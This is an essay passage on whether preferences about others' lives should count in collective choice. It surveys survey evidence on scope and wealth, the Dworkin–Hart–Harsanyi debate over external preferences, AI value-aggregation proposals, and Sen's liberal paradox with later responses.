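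Better presentation seems to help. In *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, Chung (2025) found that when people watched a high-quality video about the Amazon rainforest, the amount they said they would pay rose with the amount of conservation. The video worked as well as virtual reality. In the Alaska survey, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that people who believed a second spill would do a great deal more damage than the first were willing to pay about 2.4 times as much as otherwise similar people who expected the same damage. But people who already cared more about the coast may have been more inclined to expect greater damage.

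Faulty surveys therefore probably explain some of the flatness. The wilderness and think-aloud studies make it unlikely that people ignore quantity altogether, but neither comes close to showing a linear preference.

A survey like the one about birds could also miss a threshold in what people value. While preparing the Alaska survey, Carson and colleagues learned from group discussions that people wanted to know whether the spill threatened any species with extinction, so interviewers told respondents that it did not endanger any Alaskan bird species. Someone who cared mainly about extinction would see little difference between saving 2,000 birds and saving 200,000 if the species was safe either way, but might pay a great deal to save the last dozen.

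### What richer people pay

The formula in the first section assumed that Pavel's concern for the rest of the universe does not depend on his wealth. Surveys allow a rough test of this. If comfort has logarithmic utility, a person who becomes ten times richer loses a tenth as much comfort by giving up a given sum. If the weight *w* stays the same, that person should be willing to pay ten times as much for the same improvement elsewhere.

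*Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, by Drupp, Turk and colleagues, pools contingent valuation studies from around the world to see how the amount people say they would pay for ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, varies with income. An earlier version (2023) used 735 pairs of incomes and payments from 396 studies and found that a 1% higher income goes with a payment about 0.6% higher. At that rate, people with ten times the income would pay about four times as much, which is a smaller share of their income. The relationship was even weaker in the Alaska survey, where the predicted payment was only about a fifth higher at double the income.

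So richer people pay more, but less than the formula predicts. Perhaps extra comfort loses its appeal more slowly than a logarithm implies, or perhaps *w* falls as people get richer. We cannot tell which from the surveys. They also compare different people at one time, so they do not show what happens when the same person becomes rich. In addition, respondents themselves enjoy some of the benefits in the pooled studies.

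### Whether great wealth brings other preferences to the fore

In *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that once people have met their satiable wants, they will spend the rest of their money on whatever they tire of most slowly. If people were millions or even billions of times richer than today, they argue, even a weak wish to do good could determine nearly all their spending.

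For example, suppose someone who spends *x* dollars a year on comfort and *m* dollars a year on a cause has utility ln *x* + *m*/1,000,000. Another dollar of comfort adds 1/*x* to their utility, and another dollar for the cause adds a millionth. They spend their first $1 million a year on comfort and everything above that on the cause. The table compares this person with two others. One always gives 6% of income. The other gives 6% at an income of $100,000, and above that the amount they give rises by 0.6% for each 1% rise in income, as in the pooled surveys.

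| Yearly income | Share to the cause, linear concern | Share, fixed fraction | Share, following the surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| $10 million | 90% | 6% | about 1% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 6% | about 0.15% |

At $100,000 a year, the person with the linear concern seems completely selfish. Surveys of ordinary households could therefore miss the preference that would matter most if everyone became very rich.

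MacAskill and Moorhouse are not convinced that this preference would usually be altruistic. Someone might want ever more shrines to themselves, for example, and new technology could give rich people more ways to spend money on their own pleasures.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who are already rich give away only a modest share of their income. Billionaires own about $16 trillion in total. A real return of 5% would give them $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not much increase the share that people spend on altruism.

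The evidence is weak partly because the $800 billion includes money that billionaires reinvest. Someone who spends 2% of their investment income on comfort, gives away 6% and reinvests the rest is giving three times as much as they consume. They may plan to give more later, or they may value owning a company for its own sake, which would be another preference that wealth doesn't easily satisfy. The philanthropy figure also leaves out money spent on politics, and it may include donations made for prestige. The 6% figure is evidence against most billionaires having a strong linear wish to do good now, but it is only weak evidence about whether they have linear preferences for other things.

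Forethought's 2026 essay on moral public goods suggests that people today tend to spend a fixed fraction of their resources on moral causes, whatever the price. When they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they rarely move money from their own consumption to those charities. Someone with the utility function 0.94 ln *x* + 0.06 ln *m*, where *x* is their own consumption and *m* is the amount of the moral good they fund, would behave this way. They would always spend 6% of their resources on the cause, so if it became ten times cheaper, they would get ten times as much of it for the same money.

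This person's moral preference is satiable, since each doubling of *m* adds the same utility. Their total utility also rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so their break-even odds in the earlier contest would be as high as if they wanted only comfort. If most people are like this, and care only about what their own money achieves, abundance should make them more peaceful. But the pattern comes from how people choose to spend ordinary incomes, and Forethought is very unsure what preferences people will have in the long run.

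Even if linear preferences are rare, the people who hold them could end up owning most of the universe. Forethought argues that such people would take risks that others avoid, such as giving up secure resources near Earth for a larger claim on distant ones that somebody else might already occupy. In an earlier essay, Forethought similarly argues that people who care as much about the distant future as about the present will save more, so their wealth will grow faster.

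### What nobody has measured

No study has measured what people want done with galaxies, let alone what people or governments with real power over galaxies would want. The Alaskan survey asked households about a tax of at most $250, and the choice architects in Cologne controlled a stranger's access to at most €15. Billionaires have more power than either group, but none of them has enough money to end meat-eating throughout the universe. Surveying citizens would not be enough to predict what a government would try to do, because that also depends on its institutions and leaders.

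For now there are only guesses. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that people may want a smaller, less crowded future, just as some residents oppose new housing nearby, and that some environmentalists may want to leave space untouched. A commenter replied that crowding need not be a problem, since the Milky Way alone has enough stars for everyone alive to have a solar system. The commenter thought that preferences beyond that scale would be more like aesthetic ones, such as preferring an untouched universe to one packed with joy.

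The essay also suggests that people who could edit their own minds might choose tastes that are easy to satisfy, such as a taste for abstract mathematics or poetry. That seems plausible for tastes in comfort. But Pavel would have no reason to edit away his objection to meat-eating, because the animals would be no better off if he stopped minding.

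## Should preferences about other people's lives count in a collective decision?

Anyone who tries to give a whole population what it wants has to decide whether to count preferences about other people's lives, like Pavel's. The problem is hardest for utilitarians, who judge a policy by the total satisfaction it produces and so seem committed to counting every preference. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority living among a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing the minority is there upsets them. If the majority is large enough, removing the minority would increase total satisfaction.

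The utilitarian R. M. Hare considered such cases unrealistic because, he said, no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the legal scholar Howard Chang replies that the feelings need not be intense if enough people have them. Suppose removal takes 10,000 points of welfare from each victim and gives each bigot one point. Removal then increases the total if there are more than 10,000 bigots per victim. Counting prejudice at a tenth of its strength only raises the required ratio to 100,000 to one. A tiny minority on Earth could face that ratio, and it would be easy to reach among a million inhabited galaxies. Chang therefore argues for excluding such preferences entirely instead of discounting them.

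### Dworkin's argument

Dworkin wanted to exclude much more than prejudice. In *Taking Rights Seriously*, he argued that the only defensible form of utilitarianism counts personal preferences and ignores all external ones. One of his examples is a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favour this policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference. He might also favour it because he has contempt for black people, which is an external preference. Dworkin's argument goes roughly as follows:

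1. Utilitarianism is attractive mainly because it treats people as equals, by putting each person's wishes on a par with everyone else's.
2. When people compete for something scarce, one person's chance of getting it properly depends on how much the others want it for themselves.
3. If external preferences count too, that chance also depends on how much the others respect or like the person, or the person's way of life.
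4. This is a form of double counting. A popular person's wants enter the total once directly and again through admirers, while an unpopular person has to outweigh other people's contempt as well as their competing needs.
5. A calculation that includes external preferences therefore fails to treat people as equals, so utilitarians should leave them out.
6. Elections cannot leave them out, because a ballot does not reveal a voter's reasons. Rights solve this problem by taking away from the majority the decisions it would probably make on external grounds.

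Another of Dworkin's examples, pornography, shows how this works with numbers. Suppose a town of 100 people is deciding whether to let residents read pornographic books at home. Ten residents want to read them, and each would gain 8 points. Sixty never see the books but think reading them is wrong, and each would lose 2 points if the town allowed it. The other thirty do not care.

| Effect of allowing the books | Personal preferences | External preferences |
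|---|---|---|
| 10 readers | +80 | 0 |
| 60 objectors | 0 | −120 |
| 30 others | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +80 | −120 |

Allowing the books scores −40 when all preferences count, so the town bans them, but +80 when only personal preferences count, so the town allows them. In an ordinary vote, the ban would win 60 to 10, and nobody counting the ballots could tell that the 60 had no personal stake.

Dworkin argued in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) that people have a right not to lose goods, opportunities or liberties merely because others consider their way of life ignoble or wrong. He called this a right to moral independence. He described rights as trumps, meaning that violating this one would be wrong even if it made the community better off.

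The right does not protect everything people do in private. If reading pornography caused violent crime, or kept many people away from work, the government could restrict it for that reason. Dworkin noted that the Bible or Shakespeare might have the same effects, so this reason does not depend on a low opinion of the readers. The town could therefore count an increase in assaults, but not the sixty residents' disgust.

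### Does anyone count twice?

In *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), H. L. A. Hart, Dworkin's predecessor at Oxford, objected to the argument. He said that including an external preference means counting it only once, as the preference of the person who has it.

Dworkin's later example of Sarah, whom many people love, illustrates the disagreement. Suppose Sarah and Tom both want the last flat in a public building. It is worth 6 points to Sarah and 8 to Tom, but three other people are fond of Sarah, and each would gain a point if she got it. Sarah then wins 9 to 8. Dworkin thought Sarah's wants had counted more than Tom's. On Hart's view, Sarah contributed 6 points, her friends contributed 3 of their own, and ignoring those 3 would undercount the friends. Another critic, C. Edwin Baker, called leaving out such points "half counting".

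Dworkin replied that preferences differ from votes. A friend of Sarah's who used their only vote for her would have no influence left, and could fairly complain if officials threw the vote away. But a friend who reports one more preference to a utilitarian gives up nothing. Their preferences about their own housing keep their full weight, and they influence Sarah's housing as well. Someone who cares about many other people's lives therefore has more influence over the total than someone who cares only about their own.

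This reply works only if the calculation lets people add preferences without limit. Suppose instead that everyone had 100 points to divide among all the decisions they cared about. Sarah's friends would then have to take points from their own concerns to help her, and discarding those points would leave them with less influence than Tom. Dworkin conceded that Hart's complaint would have some force if the question were about votes. So the charge of double counting depends on how the procedure combines preferences. Dworkin himself put little weight on the phrase "double counting", which he said was meant only to summarize his argument.

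Hart also denied that outvoting a minority insults it. In his view, a utilitarian ban implies only that the minority is too small to outweigh the majority. Dworkin thought this depended on the reason for the ban. If homosexuality led to violent crime, an idea he considered incredible, a ban would mean that other people's safety had regrettably outweighed homosexuals' interests. But if the ban passes only because the majority's disgust counts, homosexuals lose their liberty because other people already despise how they live.

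Hart thought the real wrong was the loss of liberty. If the wrong were inequality, he argued, a tyrant who had banned one religion could put it right by banning all of them. Dworkin answered that such a tyrant would be acting wickedly on any view, so nobody needs a theory of rights to condemn him. In Dworkin's view, rights are needed for decisions that hurt some people but plausibly benefit the community.

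Pavel is a harder case for Dworkin than the tyrant. A ban on meat would apply to Pavel as well as to Ruth, and it might well increase total satisfaction if enough people shared his preference. Dworkin could still say that the ban fails to treat Ruth as an equal, because it depends on other people's condemnation of how she lives. But Ruth would probably complain first that she can no longer eat what she likes, as Hart would expect.

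Other writers protect liberty without excluding external preferences as a class. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, sketches a theory in which rights give extra weight to certain preferences, such as the desire to speak freely. He thinks this comes closer to explaining why people value free speech than the worry that censors have bad motives. In the town, doubling the weight of the readers' preferences would raise their total to 160 points, more than the objectors' 120. But if each objector lost 3 points instead of 2, the objectors' total would be 180, and the readers would still lose.

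In an essay reprinted in *Rights*, a collection edited by Nino (1992), T. M. Scanlon rejects strength of feeling as a measure of importance. He gives the example of a majority "feverishly committed" to making its religious practices universal and a minority with only tepid feelings about religion. He thinks neither fact bears on whether the minority should have religious freedom. That depends, in his view, on how important it is for people to control such parts of their lives, judged by a standard independent of the strength of their preferences. This deals with a fanatical majority of any size, but somebody has to decide what the standard is.

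### Nazis and utilitarians

By 1981 Dworkin relied mainly on a different argument. Suppose a community includes a Nazi who wants Aryans to get more of what they want, and Jews less, because of who they are. A utilitarian might reject the Nazi's theory as false and count only his disappointment, which is real, in the total.

Dworkin thought this was contradictory. Utilitarians can be neutral between someone who likes poetry and someone who likes pushpin, a children's game, because their theory of justice favours neither. They can't be neutral about Nazism, because their theory gives everyone's preferences equal standing and so implies that Nazism is false and that officials should oppose it. Those officials can't also have a duty to satisfy the Nazi's political preference as energetically as any other. Dworkin applied the same argument to Sarah's admirers, who may have no political theory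 but want her preferences to count double, which utilitarianism forbids.

*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (*Utilitas*, 1994) doubts that there is a contradiction. Suppose the utilitarian counts the Nazi's preference and it wins. The Nazi then gets his policy because it satisfied the most preferences, not because Aryans deserve more. This justification undermines the Nazi's own claim, since it would have supported the opposite policy if that had satisfied more preferences. Dworkin had similarly agreed that a modest utilitarianism, which only told a community how to choose a constitution, could consistently count the Nazi's vote, but his target was utilitarianism as a complete theory of justice.

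Chang also thinks Dworkin overstated the point. Utilitarians can believe a theory is false, try to talk people out of it, and still think they should count the preferences of people who still believe it. But this is awkward, because they may have to sacrifice some people's own interests to satisfy views they consider baseless, simply because those views are popular. Chang adds that Dworkin's argument would exclude preferences based on any rival theory of justice, however egalitarian.

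Chang's criticism seems right, but it answers only the charge of inconsistency. A utilitarian who counts the Nazi's preference can be consistent and still end up persecuting people. Anyone who wants to exclude such preferences therefore has to defend the moral claim that nobody's treatment should depend on how many people despise them.

### The abolitionist

Dworkin's rule is hardest to defend when it excludes the preferences of decent people. Suppose ten slaves would each gain 100 points from freedom, and 600 other people would each lose 2 points because they could no longer buy cheap slave-made goods. If only personal preferences count, slavery wins by 1,200 points to 1,000. Now add 500 outsiders who neither own slaves nor buy the goods, and who each value the slaves' freedom at one point. Freedom then wins by 1,500 to 1,200. Dworkin's rule excludes the outsiders' preferences, so the slaves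 stay enslaved.

But including external preferences doesn't reliably fix the problem. If another 400 outsiders support slavery and care just as much, slavery wins again, by 1,600 to 1,500. An abolitionist would hardly accept that result as just, since their objection to slavery was presumably never that 500 people disliked it.

Dworkin used this distinction to answer a similar objection from Hart. In 1967 England repealed laws against homosexual acts, and Hart suggested that the disinterested views of liberals had tipped the balance. Dworkin saw nothing wrong with that. He thought people should campaign and vote for what they think is just, and wrote that, without an adequate constitution, the only hope for justice is that they vote from "a disinterested sense of fairness". But he rejected treating the existence of their preference as evidence of what justice requires. He said the case for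 repeal would have been just as strong if few or no heterosexuals had wanted it, although repeal would then have been impossible in practice.

So Dworkin could welcome abolitionists at the polls while leaving their external preferences out of the utilitarian calculation. But even without external preferences, the calculation in the example favours slavery, because many small conveniences add up to more than ten ruined lives. Dworkin had other ways to resist this result, since he doubted that any familiar form of utilitarianism belonged in the best political theory, and he questioned whether one treats people as equals by invading their fundamental interests for minor gains to many others. Sartorius (1981), in *Dworkin on Rights and Utilitarianism*, complained that Dworkin's theory was still too close to utilitarianism to take rights as seriously as they deserve. The slavery example supports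 that complaint, at least against a theory that protects people only by excluding external preferences.

Dworkin's rule is riskier for those whose own preferences nobody counts. The slaves had 1,000 points of their own, but animals may have none. If the calculation includes animals' preferences, Pavel's wish adds little to them. If it doesn't, wishes like Pavel's are the only way animals can affect the result, and the rule removes those wishes. The same is true for people not yet born.

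The rule may also exclude too much to be workable. Dworkin thought minimum-wage laws were safe because they were not especially likely to depend on external preferences. Regan disagrees, arguing that most people who support a minimum wage are not paid it and want it because they think it makes society fairer. He suspects that almost every law in a large and varied democracy passes partly because of external preferences, and that they are often decisive. If so, we cannot identify which laws violate rights by how likely they are to depend on external preferences. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* adds that Dworkin's argument might create so many rights against other people's pursuit of their ends that it trivializes the idea of a right.

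*Taking Dworkin Seriously* (1985) finds a tension in Dworkin's work. He defended preferential treatment for disadvantaged groups by appealing to an ideal of a better society, yet he refused to count external preferences even when they rest on ideals. His distinction between arguing for justice and counting the people who want it may resolve this tension, because an ideal can justify a policy even if hardly anyone shares it. But officials would then have to decide which ideals are correct.

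Another difficulty concerns preferences about one's own conduct. In 1977 Dworkin said that a preference for consuming less, on condition that others have more, is "parasitic upon external preferences" and should not count either. Chang points out that a planner who followed this advice would ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and would try to make them recycle less. Chang would count moral convictions when they shape how people want to live, but exclude them when people want to impose them on others. Pavel's wish to eat only plants would therefore count, but not his wish that Ruth do the same. This seems the most defensible version of the rule.

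### Harsanyi's two exclusions

The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a utilitarianism based on preferences, at first proposed a much narrower rule. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982), he replaced the preferences people actually show with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they were among a person's true preferences.

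He made the second change because he thought our duties to others come from general goodwill. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. A sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it and has "no claim for a hearing" in deciding what is good for society.

An example from Sen, which Chang retells, shows why the source of satisfaction might matter. In one society, the government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Suppose each person is as well off in the second society as in the first. Anyone who looks only at levels of satisfaction must judge them equally good. Harsanyi can prefer the first society, because he does not count the pleasure of torture.

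This earlier rule deals with sadists but not with most nosy preferences. Harsanyi counted people's concern for their families and friends as part of their personal preferences, so Sarah would still get the flat because of her three friends' preferences. Pavel and the missionary bear nobody any ill will. The missionary may want to convert strangers out of love for them, and learning more facts need not change that.

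Other writers have looked for a rule between Harsanyi's and Dworkin's. Baker suggested excluding only preferences that deny people's equal worth. But someone who thinks heterosexuality is the only moral form of sexuality may sincerely believe that everyone has equal worth, so Baker's rule would let that person's disapproval count.

By 1988 Harsanyi had come to accept Dworkin's position. Chang quotes him as saying that "the very nature of utilitarian ethics" suggests excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones. Unlike the narrower rule, this broader one protects Ruth from Pavel, but it also excludes the abolitionist's preferences.

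### An AI that serves many people

A government that ignores external preferences still has to listen to people's arguments. This might not be true of an AI that uses preferences as its only guide. If its designers filter out the abolitionist's preference, the AI may also miss the abolitionist's reasons, unless it has another way to take them into account.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes up Harsanyi's exclusion in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences and start out uncertain about what those preferences are. In his model of how people feel about each other, Alice's utility includes Bob's wellbeing multiplied by a number that measures how much she cares about him. If the number is negative, Alice benefits when Bob suffers. Russell thinks designers could reasonably make the machines ignore preferences of this kind.

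He then adds envy, which makes Alice worse off the further Bob is ahead of her, and pride, which makes her better off the further she is ahead of him. Let *a* and *b* be their levels of wellbeing, *C* the number for caring, and *E* and *P* the numbers for envy and pride:

*U* = *a* + *Cb* − *E*(*b* − *a*) + *P*(*a* − *b*) = (1 + *E* + *P*)*a* + (*C* − *E* − *P*)*b*

Envy and pride therefore affect Bob in the same way as sadism. If *C* is 0.2, *E* is 0.3 and *P* is zero, the number multiplying Bob's wellbeing is −0.1. Alice wishes Bob well but is still slightly better off when he does worse. A machine that used only that total could misclassify her as a mild sadist. If it removed envy and pride as well as sadism, it would ignore something many ordinary people care about, such as their standing at work.

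Even a perfect filter for sadism and envy would miss Pavel, who wishes Ruth no harm.

A broader filter that excluded every external preference would require a way to tell external preferences from the rest. Dworkin doubted that this was always possible, even in principle. People may object to pornographic posters on their street because they dislike the sight of them, worry about their children's attitudes and condemn the people who buy pornography, and he thought our vocabulary for motives was too crude to separate these reasons. As a compromise for such mixed cases, he suggested allowing restrictions that do no serious damage to the people restricted. For example, a town could confine pornography shops to certain districts if their customers had to travel no further than people shopping for stereos or diamonds.

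People could also disguise their preferences. Chang points out that if satisfying an external preference counts as one of a person's own goods, any external preference can be redescribed as a personal one. Pavel might tell the AI that he wants to live in a universe without meat-eating. If the AI accepted this as a wish about his own surroundings, the filter would exclude nothing. But a filter that allowed only preferences about a person's own body and home might reject an ordinary wish to live in a friendly neighbourhood.

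*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and that acts where those wishes agree. Like Harsanyi's appeal to true preferences, this would correct people's mistakes, but it would also let their values develop. Some nosy preferences might disappear. A missionary who learned that their god did not exist would presumably stop wanting people to worship it. Other preferences might spread, and Ruth might come to agree with Pavel.

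If they still disagreed, the outcome would depend largely on what happens by default. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to bring one about. This protects Ruth if the AI would have to act to stop her from eating meat. But if she needed the AI's help to raise cattle in a new galaxy, Pavel's objection might be enough to block her. Requiring agreement therefore limits nosy preferences in some situations but gives the people who hold them a veto in others.

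Two newer proposals rely less on adding up preferences. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argues that AI should follow principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. One method he considers is a veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their moral beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be either Pavel or Ruth has reason to be wary of letting one of them control the other's diet. But someone who thinks the animals matter may ask whether the people choosing should also consider that they might turn out to be one of the animals.

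Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), reject the idea that AI should maximize humanity's combined preferences. They propose that AI systems follow norms that suit their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected agree on. An assistant that helps Ruth cook would not need to weigh Pavel's disapproval. But Pavel could still try to influence the norms for kitchen assistants, and might refuse to agree to any that allowed meat.

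### What excluded people can do

Even if it is right to exclude external preferences, people will still have them. Pavel may find Dworkin's argument fair and still care more about the animals than about fairness to Ruth. If an AI that excludes these preferences will decide how people live in every galaxy, he has a reason to oppose it or try to take control of it.

Suppose Pavel's allies get one point for each percent of galaxies without meat-eating, and Ruth's allies get one point for each percent where people may eat meat. Either side can fight for control of the AI. If they fight, each side loses 5 points, and the winner sets the rule for every galaxy.

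If the AI ignores external preferences, Ruth's allies get 100 points and Pavel's get nothing. Pavel's allies gain by fighting if their chance of winning is above 5%. If the AI counts external preferences and therefore bans meat in 30% of galaxies, Pavel's allies get 30 points without fighting, so they gain by fighting only if their chance of winning is above 35%. But Ruth's allies now get only 70 points, so they gain by fighting if their chance of winning is above 75%.

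Excluding the preferences therefore prevents a fight only if Pavel's allies have at most a 5% chance of winning, and counting them prevents one only if that chance is between 25% and 35%. If the chance were 15%, Pavel's allies would fight if the preferences were excluded, and Ruth's allies would fight if they were counted. A ban in about 15% of galaxies would then satisfy both sides, but neither Dworkin nor Harsanyi offers any moral reason for that number. It depends only on how strong the two sides are, so a group of sadists with the same chance of winning could demand just as much.

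## What does Sen's liberal paradox prove?

In 1970 Sen proved a result known as the liberal paradox, which is that no method of collective choice can satisfy two modest principles for every set of preferences people might have. The first principle is that each person should have the final say over at least something in their own life. The second is that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. Both principles seem to avoid the argument among Dworkin, Harsanyi and their critics about which wishes to count and how heavily.

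### The three conditions

The theorem is about social states, which are complete descriptions of society, including everyone's position in it. Two states can differ only in whether Ruth sleeps on her back or her belly. Each person ranks the states, possibly with ties, and a rule turns these rankings into a single social preference.

Sen required only that this social preference leave at least one best state in any set of options, meaning a state that society likes at least as much as every other option. He called a rule that always produces such a preference a social decision function. A rule fails this requirement if it produces a cycle, with society preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, because each of the three options is then worse than another.

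Write *x* Pᵢ *y* for "person *i* prefers *x* to *y*", and *x* P *y* for "society prefers *x* to *y*". The three conditions are:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every logically possible set of individual rankings.
2. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does society. In symbols, if *x* Pᵢ *y* for every *i*, then *x* P *y*.
3. Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of states. For each of them there is a pair {*x*, *y*} such that *x* Pᵢ *y* implies *x* P *y*, and *y* Pᵢ *x* implies *y* P *x*.

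Sen proved that no social decision function meets all three conditions. The third condition has to give a final say to at least two people. If it covered only Ruth, a rule that always adopted her ranking would meet all three, because it would satisfy the first two and let her decide how she sleeps.

### Prude, Lewd and one book

Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that was long banned in Britain as obscene. There are three possible states: Prude reads it (*p*), Lewd reads it (*l*), or nobody does (*n*).

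Prude would most like nobody to read the book. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let it influence Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because it would educate Prude. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | *n* | *p* | *l* |
| Lewd | *p* | *l* | *n* |

Let Prude have the final say between *n* and *p*, which differ only in whether Prude reads the book. Let Lewd have the final say between *n* and *l*, which differ only in whether Lewd does. Then:

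1. Prude prefers *n* to *p*, so by minimal liberalism *n* P *p*.
2. Lewd prefers *l* to *n*, so by minimal liberalism *l* P *n*.
3. Both prefer *p* to *l*, so by weak Pareto *p* P *l*.

Society therefore prefers *p* to *l*, *l* to *n* and *n* to *p*, so no state is best. The first condition requires the rule to work for these rankings, so no rule can meet all three conditions when the rights are arranged like this.

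A full proof must also cover other arrangements of rights. If two people have the final say over the same pair and disagree about it, they contradict each other at once. The remaining case, where their pairs have no state in common, comes up below. Sen's result also holds if the rights work in only one direction, so that Prude has only the right to refuse the book and Lewd has only the right to read it.

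### Two civilizations and a second copy

Suppose that two civilizations, Aster and Borea, live in galaxies a billion light years apart and disagree about bullfighting. Either Aster alone holds bullfights, or Borea alone does, or neither does. Aster's first choice is that neither holds them, its second is to hold them itself, with strict rules and little pleasure, and its last is that Borea holds them. Borea's first choice is that Aster holds them and gets over its squeamishness, its second is to hold them itself, and its last is that the tradition dies.

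If each civilization decides for itself whether to hold bullfights, society must prefer no bullfights to bullfights in Aster, and bullfights in Borea to no bullfights. Both civilizations prefer bullfights in Aster to bullfights in Borea, so society must too, which completes the cycle. The derivation uses only the two rankings, so it holds whether the civilizations share a border or can never exchange a signal, and whether each owns one planet or a million galaxies. Greater wealth would remove the cycle only if it changed their rankings.

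The problem in the book example remains even with a second copy. Suppose Prude gets 1 point if he does not read the book and 2 points if Lewd does not. Lewd gets 1 point if he reads it and 2 points if Prude does.

| | Prude's points | Lewd's points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reads | 3 | 0 |
| Only Prude reads | 2 | 2 |
| Only Lewd reads | 1 | 1 |
| Both read | 0 | 3 |

Prude prefers not to read, regardless of what Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read, regardless of what Prude does. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads and each gets 1 point. But each would get 2 points if only Prude read, so both prefer that outcome, even though each would be doing the opposite of what he wants for himself.

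If each man instead gets half a point for what the other does, the conflict disappears, because each still gets 1 point when only Lewd reads but gets 0.5 when only Prude does. So in this example the paradox arises when both men care more about whether the other reads than about whether they read themselves.

### Meddlers

Blau reached the same diagnosis in 1975, using only rankings. The economist Kotaro Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, describes Blau's example of two meddlers, Mr A and Mr B. A has the final say between states *x* and *y*, and B between *z* and *w*. A ranks the four states *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and B ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*.

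In A's ranking, *x* and *y* lie between *w* and *z*, so A ranks the two states that are B's business further apart than the two that are A's own. A also disagrees with B about which of B's states is better. Blau called such a person meddlesome, and B is meddlesome in the same way. This is the remaining case of Sen's proof, in which society must prefer *x* to *y* because A does, *y* to *z* because both do, *z* to *w* because B does, and *w* to *x* because both do.

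Pavel is meddlesome in Blau's sense, because he cares far more about Ruth's dinner than about his own. But Ruth does not care what Pavel eats, so they will never both prefer a state in which she gives up steak. If each decides for themselves, Ruth eats steak and Pavel eats vegetables. Pavel is miserable with this outcome, but weak Pareto does not require changing it, so there is no paradox.

One person like Ruth is enough to prevent Sen's conflict, however many meddlers surround her, as long as people's rights cover only their own private matters. If there were a cycle that included a unanimous preference, following it from worse states to better ones would improve Ruth's dinner at every unanimous step and at every step that rested on her own right. Steps that rested on other people's rights would leave her dinner unchanged. She would return to the first state with a better dinner than she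 had there, which is impossible. Sen's conflict between liberty and unanimity is therefore more of a problem for two civilizations that both meddle than for a large population in which somebody minds their own business.

### Rights that conflict with each other

In 1974, Gibbard described a different conflict, which Ruth's indifference would not prevent. Sen guaranteed each person the final say over only one pair of states. A seemingly natural extension gives each person the final say over every pair that differs only in their own private matter, but these stronger rights can conflict with each other even without weak Pareto.

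Suppose Ann wants her bedroom walls to match Ben's, Ben wants his to be different from Ann's, and each has the right to choose white or yellow for their own room. If both rooms are white, Ben would repaint his yellow. Ann would then paint hers yellow, Ben would go back to white, and Ann would too, which returns them to the start. Neither disapproves of the other's taste. The cycle arises because what each wants for their own room depends on the other's room.

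Gibbard therefore narrowed the right so that it protects a person's preference about their own walls only if they would hold that preference whatever colours others chose. Suzumura proves that these rights never conflict with each other. They can still conflict with weak Pareto, as they do when Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book. In Gibbard's own example, which has the same structure, Mr A wants both bedrooms white and cares more about B's, while Mr B wants both yellow and cares more about A's.

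Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights. If A's room is yellow and B's is white, A could insist on white walls for himself, but B could then insist on yellow for his. A would like that result less than the starting point, so Gibbard treats A's right as waived. The same applies to B, so both end up with walls in the colour they dislike. By similar reasoning, Prude ends up reading the book.

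Suzumura finds this "rather hard to swallow" and asks why anyone should have to sleep in a room painted a colour they dislike. Gibbard appealed to the libertarian tradition of free contract, which lets people trade away their rights. That would be a good answer if Mr A had signed a contract, but Gibbard infers the waiver from A's ranking, and someone might prefer the result of a bargain but refuse on principle to make it.

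### When unanimity loses its force

Sen would keep the rights and weaken the Pareto condition. He thought it a mistake to apply the condition without asking why people have the preferences they agree on. Prude and Lewd both prefer *p* to *l*, but Prude does because he fears what the book will do to Lewd, and Lewd does because he hopes to reform Prude. In a 1976 article that Suzumura quotes, Sen wrote that protecting even a little personal liberty may mean ignoring parts of people's rankings when society makes certain choices.

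He added that the people concerned might agree. In Suzumura's version of the proposal, a liberal asks society to count only those of their own preferences that are compatible with everybody's rights. The two men's rights put *l* above *n* and *n* above *p*, so any consistent ranking that respects them puts *l* above *p*. If Prude is a liberal, he still prefers *p* to *l* but does not ask for this to count. Society then no longer counts a unanimous preference for *p* over *l*, and Lewd gets the book. The result is the same if Lewd is the liberal.

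Sen's proposal needs one person, the liberal, to withhold only the preferences that conflict with somebody's rights. The liberal keeps all their preferences about their own affairs. One liberal is enough in a society of any size, because a single abstention prevents unanimity. The proposal is therefore much less sweeping than Dworkin's, which would discard every external preference.

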